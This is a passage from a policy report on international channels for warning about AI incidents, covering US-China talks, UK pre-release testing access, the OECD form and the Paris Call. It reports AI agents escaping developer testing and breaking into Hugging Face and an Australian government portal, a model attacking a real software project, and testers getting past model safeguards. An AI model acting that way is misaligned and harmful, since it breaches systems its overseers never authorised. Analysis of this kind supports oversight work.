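The November meeting was supposed to settle some of these details. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised round of the dialogue, and neither leader is known to have announced a definition of an incident, a contact point or a response time.

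Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, which he called very important. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump referred only to "joint guardrails" and that the White House did not answer a request for more detail.

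An unwritten political agreement of this kind is quick to make and needs no legislature's approval, but nobody can look up what it requires. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes a single interview in which Bessent gave differing descriptions of the agreement. In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no "major military operation" may start without a human. A warship's gun that fires at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot would break the first rule but probably not the second. Xi's published remarks about human control are consistent with either version, and also with his having agreed to neither.

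The leaders could have put their 2026 understanding in writing. On the day they met, they and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), a recap by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of weapons but is less binding, because a commander who wanted to follow it would have only a television interview as guidance.

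### The record of earlier hotlines

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a direct teleprinter line. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding to set it up in June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. Each side promised to keep the line working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, and operators tested the line every hour.

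The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when the leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the scene were going only to investigate. A US-China AI channel would let either government give a similar explanation if an AI malfunction looked like an attack. But Moscow had a reason to believe Johnson because it could watch what the aircraft did next, and an AI agent's purpose is harder to observe from outside.

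The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a better model for the AI channel's everyday work. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The legally binding agreement prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships and established signals for announcing manoeuvres. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review complaints in private. There were no inspectors or penalties. Officers on both sides credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters, though the warmer relations of the early 1970s probably helped. The navies kept using it after relations turned cold again. The United States and China do not have the kind of shared definition of an AI incident that the navies already had of a collision.

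The American record with China is much worse. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. The two militaries had no dedicated telephone line then. They had one by February 2023, but Beijing refused a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

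Better equipment would not have made Chinese officials answer American crisis calls. One common explanation is that they will not speak until the party leadership has settled its position. Another is that Beijing does not want crisis lines to work too well, because it thinks they make it safer for American forces to operate near its coast. The first explanation applies fully to AI incidents. The second applies less, because a runaway AI agent is not a military patrol. The Belgrade embassy bombing is an especially discouraging case because the Americans were calling about their own mistake, and the AI channel is meant to carry that kind of call.

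### Chips, distillation and room to grow

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the channel needs only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. In this view, named contacts and a shared way of classifying incidents would already help the two governments establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. The history of the Washington-Moscow hotline suggests that a limited channel can grow. The superpowers moved it to satellites under a 1971 agreement, and in 1987 they agreed to set up separate centres to exchange routine notices, such as those for missile tests. Routine exchanges keep staff in practice and make a message less alarming. For AI, the two governments could start by exchanging accounts of incidents that are already public, which several of the specialists VOA interviewed considered realistic.

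However, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. The rivalry has continued. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation campaigns, probably with Beijing's awareness, and China called the charge groundless. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The change took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026), and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

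Neither dispute stopped the talks. The New York meeting went ahead 12 days after the distillation charges, and the Shenzhen meeting three days after the chip rule. Rivalry has not kept the two governments from agreeing to a channel, but it is more likely to discourage them from using it, because each could use the other's candid reports against it. Bessent said in the same November interview that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that "they are dangerous". If Beijing then reported that criminals had used a Chinese model to attack a hospital, it would give Washington evidence for further restrictions. An American report on an escaped agent could expose secrets to a competitor. Triolo therefore expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

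The two governments are most likely to use the channel for incidents that the other side has noticed or soon will, when an unexplained incident would look like an attack and explaining it would reveal little. They will probably not share failures inside a laboratory or anything related to chips and distillation. For the channel to grow beyond that, technical officials would have to keep meeting when their leaders are on bad terms, as the American and Soviet navies did. They may soon have to do so, because the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

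## The network of AI institutes and Britain's access to American models

Britain has more access to American AI models before their release than China is ever likely to get. Since 2023, American developers have let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test many of their strongest models before launch, under voluntary agreements. In September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked two of these developers to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

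### What the testers do

A developer gives AISI access to a nearly finished model, usually days or weeks before launch. The testers ask it for help with biological and chemical weapons, set it hacking tasks on simulated networks, and look for ways around its safeguards. They send their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

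Developers test their own models too, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A tester can't judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon without knowing which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that information secret.

In November 2024 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published the results of a joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its biological knowledge, its hacking and programming skills, and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases, using tricks that anyone could find online. Anthropic had released the model four weeks before the findings came out.

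Pre-release testing is the closest regular practice to foreign oversight of frontier models, but it falls well short of overseeing training. Testers see a model only after its main training run is over. They don't normally inspect the training data or earlier versions, and the developer may already have used the model internally for weeks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped during OpenAI's own testing, so a later check by outsiders could have come too late. AISI also can't delay a launch, whatever it finds.

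### A network for comparing tests

Ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their AI institutes. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expected the agreement to let them share findings, datasets and expertise. The signatories also mentioned sharing information about models' risks and monitoring AI incidents, where appropriate.

The network started work in San Francisco that November, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. China was not a member, and in February 2025 it set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. China's absence matters less for testing than for warnings, because many of the best Chinese models have open weights and any institute can test them, though only after release. But the United States and China, which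 train the most capable models, can't use the network to warn each other.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and America had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute that February, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with orders to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The network's new name suits members who disagree about regulation, because they can still agree on how to measure a model's hacking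 ability even if they set different limits on it.

The network's members have run three joint testing exercises that are documented in some detail. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a text they gave it. The pilot was meant to find out how institutes in different countries could run the same test and get comparable results.

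In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five topics, including privacy and violent crime, and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader's reliability also varied by language. An institute that tests only in English could therefore pass a model that is unsafe in other languages.

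The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The organisers were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores, because methods for testing agents were still immature. The published list of participants includes all ten founding members except the United States.

None of these exercises required members to share secrets, because the models were already available. Pre-release test results are more sensitive, because a developer grants one institute access in confidence, and that institute would normally need the developer's consent to share its findings with the other members. The Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, relies on the network, but the network is not known to have carried a warning about an AI incident.

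### What the memoranda oblige

The US-UK memorandum of April 2024 is the most extensive of the agreements between pairs of governments. According to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. The European Union and the United States agreed the same month to develop testing tools together. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* describes Britain's partnership with Canada, which covers shared expertise and secondments. The AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June 2026.

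*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the American institute's own non-binding memoranda with the two companies, which would let it examine their models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart when giving the companies feedback.

A government that stops sharing under one of these documents breaks no law, and an agreement between two governments does not bind developers. The US-UK memorandum nevertheless included shared access to models among its aims, which is hard to reconcile with what the US government asked for two years later.

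### How Britain lost access and regained it

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the US government examine certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The order was voluntary, and a classified test of hacking ability determined which models it covered. Britain's AI institute is presumably a trusted partner, so the order already put Britain behind the US government in getting access. The administration finished a framework for the tests in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

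Also in June, the US government temporarily stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both of which AISI had tested before release. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a small set of approved American organisations without giving AISI access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from its pre-release testing. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies, and there were fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

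Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September, during a trip he used to promote a leading role for AISI in AI safety. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Two days after the meeting, Politico revealed the request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. "Because they're American companies," the official said, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

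According to CNA, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In a speech the next day, Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the government had achieved this through weeks of work with the US government and the developers, from a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland to the UN General Assembly. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

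News outlets disagree about what exactly the White House had asked for, and the differences affect how much Britain stood to lose.

| Account | When a developer could share a model with AISI | Could AISI still test before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mint, following Politico | After US testing | Yes, if the US finished in time |
| NDTV Profit, carrying Bloomberg | Once US authorities judged it secure | Only if they were satisfied in time |
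| CNA, following The Telegraph | After release | No |
| LBC | Not stated; it calls the request a "ban" | No |

It is also unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision. LBC says it does, but Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and nobody has published the date of the request. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, says only that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far", and quotes the company as saying it was working with the government to widen access abroad. The official told Politico that American policy had been to review every new frontier model first. Yet AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, at about the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The Americans may have already finished reviewing Astra, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official implied. Kelly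 (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts two refusals by Anthropic within a month, whereas Mint and Stan mention only Mythos 5.1.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the headlines suggest. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Nobody has said publicly whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

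### Two unequal institutes

The administration has since renamed the American centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gives it $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a loan from another government fund adds $5 million this year, and that AISI has more than three times as many staff. Most other members of the network have much less money. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that Australia's institute has 29.9 million Australian dollars for four years.

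CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* notes that AISI has no power to impose decisions on companies or governments, and neither American companies nor the federal government has to act on CAISSI's findings. But other parts of the American government can stop a model from leaving the country, as the Commerce Department did in June with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The centre's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision. The administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments the same month, and in October planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

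AISI has more influence in Britain, but this gives it no power over a model on a server in California. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's cyber security agency.

### What access without a legal right is worth

Voluntary access has been valuable, judging by what AISI has found. Transformer reports that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre. Britain needed no legislation to begin, and AISI can change its tests whenever the models change. Its director, Henry de Zoete, credits "trusted relationships" with the developers for its access to the models that mark the biggest advances. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been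 one of a handful of organisations to see Mythos and Fable early. Developers may well show more to testers who help them than to inspectors who could fine them. But money and skilled staff probably explain much of AISI's record, and a compulsory system could have those too.

The weakness, which Narayan conceded, is that Britain had no right to invoke and nobody to appeal to when Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. Six weeks passed between the model's launch and Narayan's announcement, longer than the 30 days the Americans had asked for their own review. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* had warned of this danger in July, after the export restrictions.

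Dependence on goodwill could also make testers cautious. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than a month after AISI described how Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a July test. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident. There is no evidence that the two events are connected, and American policy is enough to explain the decision. But an institute that needs permission to test models has some reason to worry about how those who grant it will react to bad news. The public can't easily check whether this affects the testers, because the government keeps quiet about much of the testing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) declined to give "a running commentary" when asked in January whether AISI had seen the latest models from four American companies.

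The obvious remedy is a law, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called in 2024 for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the government would make the testing agreements compulsory and that he was confident Trump would not object. By July the government was less committed. Asked about such powers, a minister promised none and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

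A British law would probably not have secured British access to Mythos 5.1. Such laws work mainly because companies must obey them to sell in Britain, and Anthropic was not offering this model to anyone there. If Washington forbids an export, an American company can't satisfy both governments and will almost certainly obey its own. A law would be more effective with developers that sell in Britain but refuse to let AISI test their models first. MPs complained in 2024 that some developers had done this, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

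Britain's only protection against the US government would be a commitment from that government, and Trump's hostility to international rules makes a binding one unlikely. For now, AISI's best protection may be that the Americans need its work, since their own centre is small and has no permanent head. That advantage could shrink, because a bill before Congress would give the centre $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

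## Shared reporting formats and declarations: the OECD, the G7, the Paris Call and the UN

Any government can agree with others on how to describe an AI incident, though few can test American models before release, as Britain does. A shared format lets an official in Tokyo understand a report written in Canberra. The OECD has done the most work on this, but its reporting form does not require anyone to submit a report. Governments and companies have since tried to add a promise to report through declarations, most explicitly in the Paris Call of 9 November 2026.

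### The OECD's definitions and form

The OECD's 2024 definitions separate incidents, which cause actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A serious incident involves a death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious damage to property, communities or the environment. An agent that nearly shuts down a hospital's network has caused a hazard. If it shuts the network down and patients' health suffers, that is an incident, and if a patient dies, it is a serious incident.

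These definitions rank events mainly by the harm they did, which is more useful for accident statistics than for early warnings. An agent that escapes its developer's control and hurts nobody counts only as a hazard, although other governments might want to hear about it sooner than about a delivery robot that knocks somebody over. The OECD has a category of serious hazards for such cases, but governments could easily disagree about whether a harmless escape could "plausibly" have led to much worse.

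In February 2025 the OECD added a common form, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. The form has 29 criteria in eight groups. Only seven criteria are mandatory, so a victim who knows little about the system involved can still file a report. The table shows how someone might fill in the form for the OpenAI agent that got into a Services Australia portal in June 2026, and who held the information.

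| Group of criteria | Possible entry | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Agent got into a government statistics portal, Australia, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, from 11 August |
| Harm | Unauthorised access; no sign that the agent saw patient records | OpenAI for the agent's actions, Services Australia for the portal's contents |
| People and planet | No patients known to have suffered harm | Both, in part |
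| Economic context | Public health insurance | Anyone |
| Data and input | Material the agent collected for its research | OpenAI |
| AI model | Model and version behind the agent | OpenAI |
| Task and output | Research on medical spending, using software tools | OpenAI |
| Other information | How the agent got in, and what has changed since | OpenAI for its agent, Services Australia for its portal |

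This would be useful to an official in another country because it shows that an agent doing ordinary research can end up inside a government system. But neither OpenAI nor Services Australia could have completed the form alone. In August, OpenAI had most of the answers and Services Australia had not noticed anything.

The categories also describe the breach and the system behind it much better than they describe what happened next. A government studying the case would probably learn most from how long OpenAI took to find the breach and then to report it. A submitter could include these delays in the free-text description, but could also leave them out.

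Australia and OpenAI could also classify the same breach differently in their reports. Australia could call it an incident, arguing that breaking into a government system violates laws that protect people's rights. OpenAI could call it a hazard because it found no sign that anybody's records had leaked. A common form reduces this kind of confusion, but somebody still has to decide the borderline cases.

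The OECD also runs a public database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news articles, groups those about the same event and sorts the events by type of harm. The monitor doesn't need governments to cooperate, so it is hard for a government to block, but it can't record an event until journalists report it. The victim of the Hugging Face break-in announced it, so the monitor could have picked it up within days, but it could not have recorded the Australian breach until Prime Minister Albanese announced it 97 days after it happened. The OECD has said it may let people submit reports directly, which would help with events the press ignores, though probably not with those that companies want to hide.

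### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, under Japan's presidency, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire. The OECD manages the questionnaire and publishes the answers. The questionnaire covers seven areas, including how a company evaluates risks, secures its models and manages incidents.

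Twenty organisations answered in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. Most reported having some process for finding and reducing risks, and the large developers generally reported more elaborate ones. Nobody outside the companies checks whether their answers match what they do.

A company that answers the questions on incidents explains its procedures but doesn't list its incidents. OpenAI could have given an accurate description in 2025 of how it notifies victims and still have taken 30 days to notify Australia in 2026. The questionnaire is more useful for comparing companies, since they all answer the same questions. That was an improvement on earlier voluntary commitments, including those companies made in Seoul in 2024. Speakers at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 told MLex that companies had responded patchily to these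 earlier commitments.

At their meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers commended a revised version of the questionnaire and noted that many more companies were taking part. They also planned talks on making AI risk assessments easier to compare across countries. Their declaration does not mention governments sharing incidents with each other.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G7 leaders discussed incident sharing when they met at Évian in June. But none of the leaders' published texts mentioned the Hiroshima process, and their most developed commitments on AI concerned child safety. SecurityWeek reports that the talks on AI were overshadowed by Trump's order the week before barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and that French President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly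 nationalist". The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so the Trump administration will decide how much time the group spends on AI.

### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron tried again with a different group of about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

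Press reports differ on who signed the Paris declaration, and so do the governments that published it. The table compares the signatories in the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), with those in the Canadian government's copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

| | In both lists | Only in the Dutch list | Only in the Canadian list |
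|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | None |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | None | Sakana AI |
| Civil society | None | None | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

The three extra governments probably joined late. Their leaders took part in the meeting, the Dutch copy appeared the following morning, and Canada described the statement as open to new endorsements. That doesn't explain why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is missing from the Dutch list. The texts also differ by one word. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include "verification" among the matters that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy does not.

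*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated the warning channel with China, still joined the discussion. The European Union was not even listed as a participant, although it makes AI law for three of the signatories, according to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Among the companies that signed, only OpenAI and Anthropic train models as strong as Google's, so their signatures matter most. Hugging Face's signature also matters because the Call covers both parties to the best-known incident of the year, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

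### What the signers promised

The signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and particular attention to hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods as well as results. This would help governments without their own testing institute. The Call does not specify who decides whether a finding is too sensitive to publish, and developers will often have a commercial reason to say that it is.

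Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence limits this to what is consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test some of its models could probably comply without changing anything.

Developers also promised to have mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, including during training and internal use. That would cover internal tests like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped. But developers decide when to use these mechanisms, and the promise gives governments no power to stop a training run and no right to be told that one has started.

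In its strongest wording, the Call commits signers to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. What this requires depends on the country. It requires nothing where a government has not set or recognised any standards for frontier models, and the US federal government relies on voluntary promises.

The Call's promise to share warnings is surprisingly weak, given that its signers describe rapid alert systems as essential. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They don't promise to build the mechanism, or even to reach a decision about it. The Call sets no deadline for warnings and names no office to receive them.

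The Paris Call is broad, though. It covers warnings between companies, between governments, and from companies to governments. It includes "precursor signals" of serious harm as well as actual harm, so it covers many near misses, which California's reporting law mostly excludes. If the Call had existed in the summer, it would have applied to the agents that an OpenAI team saw reaching the internet in May, provided somebody judged them a sign of serious danger. It would have been hard to show that OpenAI broke its commitment by taking 30 days to tell Australia, because the Call doesn't specify how many days count as "timely".

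The promise on whistleblowers is firmer. Governments commit to offering secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation. These channels could help expose incidents inside a laboratory, which are otherwise the easiest to hide, even though dozens of employees may know about them. A safe channel raises p, the chance of discovery in the reporting rule.

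Most of the employees who would know work in the United States. A French official can listen to an engineer in San Francisco but can't stop the engineer's employer from firing them. The channels will be more useful in London and Paris, where some of the signatory companies have staff.

Governments only recognise a need for laws that make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The stated aims are to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. Clear liability would give developers a reason to prevent incidents. But firms that fear lawsuits tend to stop sharing information about incidents, and the signers did not agree to protect companies that report them. If governments write the liability rules before adding that protection, they may get fewer warnings than they do now.

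### Whether a call without penalties is worth having

Critics immediately objected that the Call had no means of enforcement. They included CeSIA, a French AI safety group, according to Stanciuc, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. As evidence against voluntary standards, he pointed to the bereaved families of Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where a mass shooting took place in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT months earlier but had not told the police. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

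The French government argues that the Call brings companies into an international effort. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the presidency described it as the first declaration to gather commitments from AI companies to a coordinated international response. That slightly overstates its novelty, since companies made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. But this time governments and developers signed the same text, which makes sense because developers hold most of the information. A voluntary text also attracts governments that regulate differently. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

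France used this method in 2018, when President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which dozens of governments and hundreds of companies signed. The United States didn't join until 2021, so an American refusal today may not be permanent. China never joined. The Call didn't stop governments from hacking each other, and it is hard to point to an attack that it prevented.

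The critics have the stronger case on warnings, because the signers promised very little that anyone could hold them to. They may be too pessimistic about evaluation, since governments can publish comparable test results with little effort and outsiders can easily see whether they have. The signers have not set a date for the repository, but if it is still empty in a year, the critics' doubts about it will also have proved correct.

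In a rival appeal to the Paris Call on 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. This appeal is probably the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that the Paris text cites approvingly. Governments are issuing declarations faster than they are setting up the offices to carry them out.

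### The UN, the G20 and China's new organisation

The United States and China both belong to the United Nations, which set up two bodies on AI in 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and presented its first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Near-miss reports would help with that problem, but the panel assesses evidence and cannot require companies to provide it.

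The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies and researchers. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Most other groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building up their own AI capacity first, since most countries have no frontier developer and worry more about being left behind than about an escaped agent. As a result, few of those countries champion incident sharing. The Dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027, and it has no mandate for a third.

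On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments. The United States will be hard to persuade. It sent a White House adviser rather than a minister to Geneva, and its science adviser opposes global governance of AI.

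The American government is willing to sign some international statements on AI. In June it and 34 other countries signed one that favours growth, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supplies of chips and minerals. It will be less receptive to a proposal that it thinks would hold back American companies than to one about security or trade, and it could see incident sharing either way.

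Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to promote international standards. He has also offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the European Union. It would bring the main absentees from Paris into talks with a government that knows how to test models. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block or dilute anything Britain proposed.

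China is setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation, which fits what most governments told the UN they wanted. It could later collect incident reports, and its members might trust it more than a forum that Western governments dominate. But American developers would have little reason to send it reports, and the US government would probably object if they did.

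### Where a government could send a report today

| Body or agreement | United States | China | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Member | Not a member | News articles about incidents |
| G7 Hiroshima questionnaire | Member | Not a member | Companies' accounts of their own procedures |
| Paris Call | Did not sign | Did not sign | Nothing yet |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Member state | Member state | Research findings, and statements by governments and others |
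| G20 | Member | Member | Nothing on incidents |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Founder | Nothing yet |

None of these offers governments a known channel for reporting AI incidents confidentially. The OECD comes closest because it has a form and a database, but it has not combined them into a service that an official could use during an emergency.

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its systems today would have to contact the developer, an embassy or another country's cyber security agency. Cyber security agencies already exchange warnings about hackers and software flaws, and the signers of the Paris Call want to build on such arrangements. Building on them is sensible for break-ins, where the agencies know what evidence to ask for and whom to call. The arrangements are less well suited to a report that a model has deceived its developer, because there may be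 no intruder to trace or software flaw to fix.

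## The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention: what binding law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the largest AI developers to report serious incidents, and regulators can fine those that don't. The law covers American and Chinese companies as well as European ones if they sell in the EU. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has drawn up the first binding treaty on AI, but the treaty requires much less of developers.

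### How a European law reaches California

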